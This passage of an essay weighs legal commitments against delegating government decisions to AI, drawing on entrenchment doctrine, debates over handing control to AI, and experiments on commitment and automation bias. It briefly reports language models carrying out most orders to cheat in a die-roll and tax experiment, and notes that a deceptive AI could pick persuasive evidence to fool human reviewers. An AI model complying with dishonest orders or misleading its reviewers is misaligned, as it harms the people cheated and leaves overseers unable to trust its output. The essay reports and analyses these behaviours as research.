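Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the whole doctrine against entrenchment should be abandoned. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself. They deny that such a law is a disguised constitutional amendment, because it couldn't expand the government's powers or abolish a constitutional right, and a real amendment could overturn it. They also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make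 a law expire on a set date. Such a clause stops a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, much as an entrenching clause stops it from repealing one by an ordinary vote.

A legislature could try to get round the ban by declaring that two-wheelers built after 1900 are "shmicycles". Posner and Vermeule reply that courts see through such evasions all the time. Courts would find this harder with AI, because a government could escape a law reserving decisions for humans by having people oversee the AI in name only. A court would then have to decide how much thought a person must give a decision for it to count as human.

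Their best argument is that a legislature could replace a park's concrete paths with gravel instead of entrenching a ban on bicycles. A later majority that wants bicycles would then have to pay to repave the paths, and may decide that it costs too much. The first legislature would have bound the second without any special voting rule, and no court would object. Levinson and Sachs (2015) likewise describe the case for policing formal but not functional entrenchment as "uneasy".

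Delegating to AI can be hard to reverse, since a ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers may need years to replace them. A bare majority may delegate in this way, but under the doctrine that a legislature cannot bind its successors, it may not forbid the next government to delegate. So although the doctrine sounds neutral between generations, it can leave a ban on delegation easier to undo than delegation itself.

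A legislature that wanted to resist delegation could also use physical barriers, as with the missile system that has no launch connection, or it could give the decision to another body. Posner and Vermeule describe how members of Congress who expected to give in to voters at home could have an outside commission choose which military bases to close. Congress could still overrule the commission, but only by openly taking back the decision. An AI regulator of that kind would be compatible with the old doctrine that a legislature cannot bind its successors, but it would be easy to abolish.

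### Whether people should keep the authority

The argument so far has assumed that the main danger is delegating too early. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), worries more that people will keep control for too long. Adelstein argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and quick enough to keep up with very fast technological change. Adelstein compares giving humans a veto at that stage to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

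The systems Adelstein has in mind would change their values as they reasoned about ethics. Adelstein argues that fixing present human values would be a grave error, because nearly every past society committed moral horrors without noticing and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. People today barely consider the suffering of wild animals, and might treat conscious digital minds just as badly. Adelstein guesses that a future steered by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that an unguided, human-run future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

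Those figures are guesses, and they depend on counting value across enormous numbers of future beings. The argument also needs AI systems whose moral reasoning people can check, which is difficult if the systems are meant to reach conclusions that people would reject. But Adelstein doesn't want a handover now, and his conditions for one include strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, stable preferences, and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company. Someone who wanted to reserve decisions for people until AI had earned more trust could adopt much of that list, but would disagree with Adelstein about the rule itself. He is wary of short-term measures against handoff, specifically those that make it harder for AI to make government decisions, because such measures make it less likely that a handoff will ever happen.

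In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes people in San Francisco's AI industry who regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. Humans would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo objects to this outcome, and cannot see what democracy would mean under such rule or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

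Adelstein thinks democratic participation may be valuable only for the decisions it produces, and adds that refusing political rights to vast numbers of digital minds would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. If participation matters in itself, as Teslo's argument suggests, better decisions cannot fully make up for its loss. No test of an AI system's competence could settle whether it does, so lifting a rule automatically once the system passes its tests presupposes that participation matters only for its results. But self-determination is also a poor basis for a permanent ban, because the voters of 2046 are entitled to decide for themselves too.

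Some people in the industry do seem to want to be bound. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo as saying that some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. They are closer to Ulysses than Elster's constitution-makers were, although a law that granted their wish would also restrain competitors who had not asked for it. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, the alternatives to handing over control are either worse or too unstable to last.

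### Does waiting keep options open?

A common argument for restraint is that people can lift a ban later but may be unable to take power back from an AI system, so they should wait until they know more. This argument does not depend on who would govern better.

An invented example shows what this requires. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an AI system is good. Delegating to it now is worth 50 if it is good and does 100 of irreversible harm if it is bad. Society can instead spend a year on tests that will reveal whether the system is good, but the delay lowers the value of delegating to a good system from 50 to 45. Delegating now is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average, because society then delegates only if the system is good. The other rows each change one assumption.

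| Assumption | Delegate now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 | 40.5 |
| People can reverse a bad delegation, at a total loss of 5 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| The year's delay costs 15 | 35 | 31.5 |
| The tests reveal nothing, and society delegates anyway | 35 | 30.5 |
| There is a one-in-five chance that the ban stays after good results | 35 | 32.4 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row. The second row is the ordinary case of a tax office that can switch its software off, so irreversibility is no reason to wait. The third resembles medicine or driving, where people may die because of a delay. A legislature can repeal the ban but can't reverse those deaths, so waiting can also do irreversible harm. The same is true if a rival uses the time to gain a permanent advantage.

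The last row puts numbers on Adelstein's worry. A ban would have its own defenders, and in this example waiting becomes the worse choice if there is only about a 14 percent chance that the ban outlives its purpose. Someone who shared Adelstein's view of the future would put the gain far above 50, so even a small chance of the ban lasting too long would matter a great deal. They would also have to put the harm from a hostile system far above 100.

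Adelstein also challenges the asymmetry. Humans have kept harmful institutions in place for long periods, so it isn't obvious that leaving power with humans, who may later pass it to AI, is less risky than the reverse. This seems to overlook that human rulers die and need other people's cooperation while they live, whereas a hostile and more capable AI system might face neither limit. Adelstein accepts that an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But the legal right to reverse it wouldn't be enough, since after a decade of only reviewing a system's decisions, people might no longer know how to make them. A Forethought podcast with Adelstein raised the opposite possibility, that people should "tie themselves to the mast" as Ulysses did, by making the handoff permanent so that they couldn't reverse it if they changed their minds about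 AI.

Waiting can also rule out options that exist only while people are uncertain. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares these options to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will dominate after AI surpasses humans, both may gain from promising to share power. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has no reason to agree, so such deals happen "early, or never". The same could be true of a mutual limit on delegation, because a government that might fall behind has more reason to accept the limit than one that knows it has won.

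The drawback is that people would be settling very large matters before they understood them. Forethought therefore suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone may stake, and voiding deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. One reader replied that powerful parties have often broken their agreements once they gained the advantage.

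## Experiments on commitment and on people who check AI decisions

Researchers can test on a small scale whether people keep a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. They have offered commitment devices to savers and smokers, and asked groups of strangers to manage a resource that later groups will need. Other experiments test whether people who check a machine's decisions notice when it is wrong, which a rule on AI would depend on.

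### Savers and smokers who bind themselves

The Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, offered some clients an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its only benefit to clients was the restriction. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and chose at random who would receive the offer. Of the 710 people who received it, 202 opened an account.

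A year later, savings in the group chosen for the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81 percent of what clients had held at the start. A third group had received only a visit from a marketer who encouraged them to save. The offer group's savings grew by an average of 288 pesos more than that group's, a difference that was not statistically significant, although people in the offer group were still more likely to have increased their savings. Half of those who signed up never added anything to their opening deposit. Of the 62 who locked their money until they reached a target sum, six reached it within the year.

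The same bank later tested a harsher contract on smokers (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who failed or missed the test lost the whole balance to charity. The bank offered the contract to 781 smokers, of whom 83 signed, and two-thirds of those who signed failed.

The offer still seems to have helped. In a surprise test a year after the start, when no deposits depended on the result, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where roughly 9 to 15 percent passed. The ranges are wide because more than a third of the smokers could not be found, and the estimates depend on how many of them had quit. Surprisingly, in the largest wave of the experiment, even people who *declined* the contract quit more often than the control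 group (10.7 percent against 8.5 percent, assuming everyone the bank did not test was still smoking). Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have changed some people's behaviour, though chance could also explain a gap that small. They disclose that two of them had ties to stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

Another group of smokers received cards with pictures of a blackened lung or rotten teeth, which had no detectable effect. A year later, fewer than half of those interviewed remembered the cards and knew where they were. Declarations of principle about AI may be more like the cards than the deposits, since nobody loses anything by forgetting a declaration.

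### Penalties that are too small

In the smoking experiment, signers who passed had put an average of 1,080 pesos at risk by the end, compared with 277 for those who failed. That doesn't prove that larger stakes help, because people who were already succeeding had more reason to keep paying in. John (2018) looked at the choice of penalty more directly in *When Commitment Fails*.

John worked with another Philippine bank and 913 people on low incomes who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. Half were offered a schedule of weekly or fortnightly deposits. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and charged a penalty that went to charity. Clients chose the penalty when they signed up, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. About 27 percent accepted the offer. Of those, 80 percent chose the minimum penalty, and 55 percent defaulted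 and lost roughly a day's wage.

Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the whole plan, whereas bad luck would have caused defaults at scattered times. John thinks many clients knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to change their behavior. In the survey data, people who showed signs of inconsistency and also admitted to feeling temptation were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. The measure of temptation is rough because it comes from questions about imaginary restaurant vouchers. John also discusses over-optimism about income and persuasive marketers as possible causes.

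A legislature could make the same mistake. In the earlier worked example, officials counted a later loss of 16 at half its value, and a penalty of 8 made them act as the planner wanted. Suppose the legislature believes that officials count the loss at 70 percent of its value, so it sets the penalty at 4.8, which would be enough if the belief were correct. Because officials actually count the loss at half, they will delegate whenever the immediate gain exceeds 8 + 4.8 = 12.8. At a gain of 14 they break the rule and incur the penalty, so the country is harmed by both the premature delegation and the rule meant to prevent it. In John's model, a penalty below the effective level is always worse than none.

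Low rates of follow-through are common in the studies John reviews. The main exception is a 2015 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a daily target.

| Study | Commitment | Accepted | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Savings locked until a date or a target sum | 28% | 10% of those with a target sum reached it in a year | Savings stay locked |
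| Giné and colleagues | Deposits that smokers lose if they fail a test | 11% | 34% | All deposits |
| John | Regular savings instalments | 27% | 45% | A penalty the saver chose |
| Kaur and colleagues | Daily work targets | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

The workers in Kaur's experiment set themselves low targets but did not choose the penalty for missing them, which was large. That combination may suit a law on AI better than the savers' contracts do. A government could make a modest promise it is fairly sure it can keep, such as keeping judges in charge of sentencing, and let someone who would not face the penalty decide its size.

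People can benefit from a plan they fail to complete. In John's experiment, people who received the instalment offer saved 429 pesos more on average than the control group, penalties included. A second group, offered an account that only restricted withdrawals, like the Green Bank's, saved 148 pesos more than the control group. Some of the smokers who failed told the researchers that they had spent less on cigarettes. A rule on AI that officials eventually break might likewise delay some delegations.

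The savings accounts in both experiments also had escape clauses. Clients could withdraw their money early after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and the Green Bank required a hospital bill or a death certificate as proof. Nobody in either experiment used the clause during the first six months. So an exception need not ruin a commitment if outsiders can check whether it applies. It is less clear what evidence a government could offer if it claimed that a rival's AI had left it no choice.

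### A vote that binds everyone

Unlike failing to save, which mainly hurts the saver, over-delegating to AI could harm people who are not yet born, and a few impatient ministries or companies could undo everyone else's restraint. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game with both features in *Cooperating with the future*.

Five people recruited online form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units worth money. Each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each round, there is an 80 percent chance that another generation follows. Later players can't reward or punish earlier ones, so someone who cares only about money takes 20.

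When players chose individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10. Yet in most groups a minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 pools that reached a second generation, only four were still full, and by the fourth generation none were.

In another 20 pools the players voted. Each proposed an amount, and all five received the median, which is the middle proposal when the five are ranked by size. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Suppose three players want 10 each and two want 20. Without a vote they take 70 and destroy the pool, but with a vote each gets the median of 10, so they take 50 and the pool refills. Voting also raised the share of players who proposed 10 or fewer to 88 percent, probably because nobody had to worry about holding back while others took more.

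The researchers then let the vote bind only three of the five players, while the other two took what they liked. If the three take 10 units each, they use 30 of the 50 that the group can safely take. One outsider can then take the remaining 20, and the pool is lost if the other takes anything. The three could take less to make room, but if both outsiders take 20, the three can have only about 3 units each. They would lose most of their money protecting the pool, while the outsiders gave up nothing. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5 percent under the partial one. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. An agreement on AI that left out one leading developer would have a similar weakness if that developer could cause the harm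 alone.

The full vote worked less well when people had to give up more to stay within the safe limit. For each 10 units the researchers took off the limit, a pool's chance of survival fell by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that rules on AI could work less well if the gains from delegating keep growing.

The players could win at most a dollar, and they knew exactly how much was safe to take, but nobody knows how much delegation is safe. A later study by Hauser and others examined ambiguous tipping points and also concluded that democratic institutions can help sustain cooperation for the future.

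The game is also a limited guide to writing a constitution, because each generation voted only for itself and could not bind the next. Later generations kept choosing restraint when their turn came. This is closer to what Waldron wants, a majority free to decide afresh, than to an entrenched rule. Voting also worked only because most players cared about those who came after them. The researchers point out that five selfish players would vote to empty the pool. Similarly, if most voters wanted to hand decisions to AI quickly, a binding vote would speed up the handover.

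### Orders that people refuse

An official may want to delegate a decision to a machine because it is faster, or to get something done without having to order it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on the second motive.

In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for a one, two for a two and so on. They could earn more by lying. About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to let a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

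- When they wrote an exact rule for each number, about 75 percent were honest.
- When they chose the examples that the program would learn from, about 50 percent were.
- When they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were.

The results were almost the same when people could choose whether to delegate. With the dial, participants could get the program to cheat without telling it to lie. Similarly, a minister might set a benefits system the goal of cutting payments without ever having to tell a caseworker to refuse a valid claim.

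The experiments also compared how people and language models responded to written orders. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the orders to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 percent of such orders in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in a tax game where cheating took money from the Red Cross. Adding a blunt prohibition to the user's message reduced the models' compliance the most, while a general reminder about fairness was less effective.

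The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now several generations old, so the percentages may be quite different today. The human result will not become outdated in the same way. It is relevant to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments will stop needing their staff, since obedient software would not refuse orders as people sometimes do. People's willingness to refuse is a reason to reserve some decisions for them even if they are no more accurate than AI.

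Köbis and colleagues also found that 74 percent of participants would rather do the task themselves next time, and they suggest making that the default. This is encouraging, but the participants had only a few cents at stake and no competitor.

### Noticing that the machine is wrong

One cause of nominal oversight is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Much of the recent experimental work on automation bias with AI comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers and plant mistakes in the AI's advice.

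One such trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, so the training had not fully protected them from the effect of bad advice.

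An earlier study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

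These experiments measure how people respond to AI errors, but they include errors more often than a good system would make them. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Pathologists did worse by adopting its mistake in only 12 readings, and accuracy rose overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found clear automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make people follow wrong advice more closely when the bias occurred. The pathologists in that experiment were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first opinion, even correct ones.

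That reluctance has costs too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer questions alone and then again after seeing an answer from an AI system called CORA, with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The two kinds of mistake they could make with CORA's advice were far from equally common:

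- In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them.
- In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctor stayed wrong in 61 of them.

The study's counts also imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5 percent of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher on these questions if they had accepted everything it told them. Anyone who argues for human review on grounds of accuracy has to account for results like this one, which supports the worry that a rule could keep people in charge after AI has begun to make better decisions than they do.

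The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt this kind of review. When CORA was wrong and the doctor saw nothing in its sources to support its answer, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When a source did seem to support CORA's answer, the doctor kept the correct one in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so harder questions might explain part of the gap. But such review would fail against a system whose errors are persuasive, and a deceptive system would presumably choose its evidence carefully.

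Reviewers do catch mistakes in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (made-up statements) in 6.5 percent of its responses. They usually spotted these, and with the model's help they made fewer errors and produced assessments that evaluators preferred. The trial did not test AMIE alone, so it does not show how much the cardiologists added to the model's performance.

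The case for pairing doctors with AI is weaker in trials that also test the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors consulted the AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

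In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, a task closer to office work than to surgery. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Showing people the AI's reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, also covered in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Rule-makers might do more by making it as quick to overrule the system as to approve its decision, so that officials don't have to fill in an extra form when they disagree.

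The people who gain most from AI advice may be the least able to check it, which complicates the case for review. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In the mammogram study, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled. If this pattern holds, the earlier example of hospitals cutting back on training is more serious.

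### What happens outside the laboratory

A bank enforced the savers' and smokers' contracts, but a legislature can repeal its own penalties. The participants had also volunteered, and they paid for their own failures. Between 58 and 89 percent of the people offered these contracts turned them down. A law would bind unwilling people too, and if ministers broke it, the consequences might fall on taxpayers or later ministers instead.

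A rival state is even harder to imitate in an experiment. The two unbound players in the partial vote come closest, but they could not use what they took against the other three, and no player's earnings depended on what others in the same generation took. No one in these experiments risked losing a war by keeping a promise, so the results do not show whether a rule would survive that pressure.

All of this evidence is short-term. John followed savers for about 130 days, the smoking study ran for a year, and the doctors in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes. The mammogram readers saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. Officials who saw mostly correct suggestions for ten years might become far more trusting, or they might learn where the system tends to fail. AI systems improve every few months and cigarettes do not, so the temptation to delegate would also change over those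 years. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes another limit, which is that most randomised studies of AI-supported diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than live conversations with patients.

Researchers could also score the reviewers only because they already knew the right diagnosis. Nobody will know the right answer for a treaty negotiation or a national budget. If an AI system recommends one course and a minister chooses another, people may argue for decades about which was better, and in the meantime they will have to decide how much to delegate to the system.

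## Cross-country studies of central banks, budget rules and constitutions

Governments have long restricted themselves, although a legislature has no bank deposit to lose if it breaks its own rule. Researchers have counted how often these restrictions last. The largest bodies of evidence concern central banks, budget limits, presidential term limits and constitutional rights. All of them involve officials who could gain something now by breaking a rule, though none involves AI.

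### Central banks

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story. Frog puts the cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, but Toad points out that they can open the box. Frog then ties it with string and puts it on a high shelf, but Toad points out that they can climb a ladder.

To test whether the law restrains governments, one study scored the central bank charters in force in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It rated 16 provisions from 0 to 1, including how long the governor serves and how much the bank may lend to the government. In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, and the limits on lending accounted for almost all of that association.

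In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-median legal independence and some of the highest inflation in the sample. How often the central bank's governor changed was a better predictor. The study's estimate implies that one extra change of governor every four years goes with inflation of about 19 percent in a country that would otherwise have 10 percent. Governors can also lose their jobs over inflation, because people blame the bank for it. Turnover and inflation each predicted the other a decade later, which Cukierman and colleagues describe as a vicious circle.

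In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 OECD countries. They found that inflation was higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment. These results fit Kydland and Prescott's model and made independence appear to have almost no downside.

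But a country's dislike of inflation may lead it both to make its central bank independent and to keep inflation low. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists this kind of reverse causation among the objections to the early studies, and Posen (1995) tested a version of it in *Declarations Are Not Enough*. Posen argued that financial firms lose from inflation and protect the central bank when it fights inflation, so independence lasts where those firms are united and politically effective. His index of their strength combined four national traits, including whether banks may also deal in securities or insurance and whether the country is federal. Across 17 rich countries, a higher score went with both a more independent central bank and lower inflation. When he controlled for that score, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

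The index is crude and doesn't measure what bankers said or did. Federal countries may also have low inflation for other reasons. The 68 observations come from 17 countries whose institutions changed slowly, so they hold much less information than 68 independent observations would. Still, Posen's account, unlike a purely legal one, explains how banks in countries such as Brazil adapted to decades of very high inflation and lost their reason to oppose it.

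Newer indices follow countries through many reforms, so researchers can compare each country with its own past. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) scores 155 countries on 42 criteria and counts 370 reforms since 1923, with 279 increasing independence and 91 reducing it. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries since 1970 and counts 345 increases and 74 reductions. Of the 174 reforms since 2000, 42 reduced independence. These legal commitments are therefore fairly easy to loosen, though the reductions are usually small. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque) found reductions in 76 countries but large ones in only 15. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* adds that legal independence becomes more vulnerable when populism rises in a country.

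The newer data also contradict the 1992 result for poorer countries. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) estimates that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top eventually lowers annual inflation by 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and by 10.3 points in developing ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the older data stop in 1989, before most developing countries had reformed their central banks.

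To avoid reverse causation, Jung and colleagues look at reforms that countries adopted under the influence of their neighbours, which should depend less on a country's own dislike of inflation. They find that these reforms restrained money growth in democracies but had no significant effect in autocracies. The method works only if neighbours' reforms affect a country's inflation solely through its own reforms, which is doubtful because neighbours often share crises and trading partners.

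*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that making a central bank more independent should matter most where politicians are only partly restrained. Where courts and voters already restrain politicians, inflation tends to be low, so the reform has little effect. Britain, for example, had low inflation before the Bank of England became independent. Where nothing restrains politicians, they ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, and hyperinflation followed.

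Acemoglu and colleagues studied 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, grouped by how tightly institutions constrain the executive. After reforms that made central banks more independent, inflation fell mainly in the middle group. They found a clear difference between this group and the most constrained countries, but in many of the tests they could not distinguish it from the least constrained group. Governments also tended to adopt central bank independence as part of a wider campaign against inflation, and in Bolivia and Chile inflation had begun to fall before the reform. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call their results correlations.

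They also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect. In the middle group, where independence seemed to lower inflation, government spending tended to rise afterwards, by as much as 5 percent of GDP in the long run on one estimate. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991. A few years later President Ernesto Samper, weakened by a scandal over drug money, needed political support and could no longer obtain it with cheap central bank credit, so his government raised public employees' wages instead. A law reserving sentencing for judges could similarly shift delegation elsewhere if courts responded by letting AI systems decide who gets bail.

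A government can leave a central bank's legal independence intact and still replace its governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, read news reports on 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000 and judged 38 percent of them politically motivated. The share was 13 percent in advanced economies and 48 percent in emerging markets. Countries' scores for legal independence hardly correlated with how often they made politically motivated changes. After such changes, interest rates fell, while inflation and economic growth rose. The extra growth gives governments a reason to replace governors, although forecasters did not expect it to last. Classifying motives takes judgement, and the researchers settled the harder cases by agreement among themselves.

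Only some clauses in a central bank's charter seem to matter. Posen reports in *When central banks buy bonds* that later work traced all of legal independence's power to predict inflation to two features: whether the government can fire the governor without cause and whether it can force the bank to buy its bonds. Both are specific acts that somebody would notice. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be protection from dismissal and a short list of things that no minister can order it to approve. These might do more than a long mission statement.

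### Budget rules

A budget rule sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum deficit, and governments publish the figures that show whether they have kept to it. If measurement were enough to make a commitment hold, budget rules should hold better than other commitments.

Fewer than ten countries had a budget rule in 1990, and about 105 had at least one by 2021, according to a dataset kept by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, tracks whether EU members stay within limits on their deficit, debt, structural balance and spending growth. Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce, who built the tracker, found that governments complied only a little more than half the time from 1998 to 2019. Luxembourg and Sweden complied much more often than France and Italy.

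Penalties have not closed the gap. EU law allows fines for excessive deficits in the euro area, but other member governments can vote them down, and each may want leniency later. The EU has never collected such a fine. When Spain and Portugal became liable in 2016, it set the amount at zero. In terms of the earlier worked example, the breach cost set out in law was well above what anyone was willing to impose.

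A limit can influence governments that don't strictly obey it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the IMF studied the EU's deficit ceiling of 3 percent of GDP and concluded that it pulled deficits toward that level, making both large deficits and surpluses rarer. A cap on how much authority an AI system may hold could likewise restrain the agencies keenest to delegate while encouraging cautious ones to delegate up to the cap.

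Governments can also meet a budget rule's numerical limit without achieving its purpose. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff showed in 2006 that EU governments had used accounting items outside the official deficit to hide borrowing, so debt rose by more than the reported deficits implied. Nominal oversight of AI systems evades a limit on delegation in the same way.

The pandemic tested the escape clauses. The EU activated its general clause in March 2020, suspending the usual adjustment requirements, and kept it in force until the end of 2023, by then also citing the war in Ukraine and energy prices. Worldwide, around nine in ten countries with deficit limits exceeded them in 2020. IMF economists credited the clauses with giving governments room to respond to the health crisis, but also found that rules had not prevented a large build-up of debt over the years, and that once debt passes its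 limit, governments rarely bring it back down.

In July 2025 the EU activated a different clause for 15 member states so that they could spend more on defence, and Germany had already loosened its constitutional debt brake for the same purpose. These decisions may well have been right, but they were responses to a change in the threat from a rival, and a rule on AI would have to withstand a similar excuse. The EU clause limits the extra spending to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for four years. An escape clause for AI could also have a ceiling and an end date, although delegation may be harder to reverse than a year's extra spending.

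Countries with budget rules run smaller deficits, but Caselli and Julien Reynaud found that this link disappeared when they separated the effect of a rule from the attitudes of those who adopt it. They examined 142 countries from 1985 to 2015 and, like Jung and colleagues, used adoption by neighbouring countries to make that separation. An effect remained for rules that scored well on design features such as legal force and independent monitoring. This is encouraging for people who draft rules carefully, but merely having a rule may be little more than a sign that a government was already fairly prudent.

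### Presidential term limits

*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* calls term limits "precommitments" by which a society restricts its ability to keep a popular leader. Breaches are unusually easy to see because everyone knows when the president should leave.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay in office, and two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half tried.

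Most of these presidents sought to amend the constitution, and none ignored it outright. Others replaced it and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a court to reinterpret the term limit, installed a loyal successor they could control, or delayed the election. In 2017, Bolivia's constitutional court ruled that the limit violated the president's political rights. A government that wanted to evade a rule on AI could probably also leave the text unchanged and ask a friendly court to rule that a person who can switch a system off is the one making its decisions.

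When presidents failed to evade term limits, it was usually because of widespread popular resistance, including within their own party. Courts mostly did little to stop evasion and often approved it. Colombia's court was the main exception. It had accepted an amendment that gave Álvaro Uribe a second term, but in 2010 it blocked the referendum that could have given him a third.

The effect of the limits themselves is harder to measure. Some of the presidents who left on time would have lost the next election or did not want to stay, so counting their departures as successes overstates what the rule achieved. But a president who expects protests may never try to stay, so the number of failed attempts understates the effect of public resistance. A term limit also sets a final day, which gives people a reason to assemble on that day if the president stays past it, whereas gradual delegation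 to AI may offer no such date.

*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit that makes them sit out one term than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. While they are out of office, their rivals have time to grow stronger. By the same reasoning, companies and ministries might accept a five-year restriction on AI decisions more readily than a permanent one, and its defenders could use those years to organise.

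### Constitutions and the rights in them

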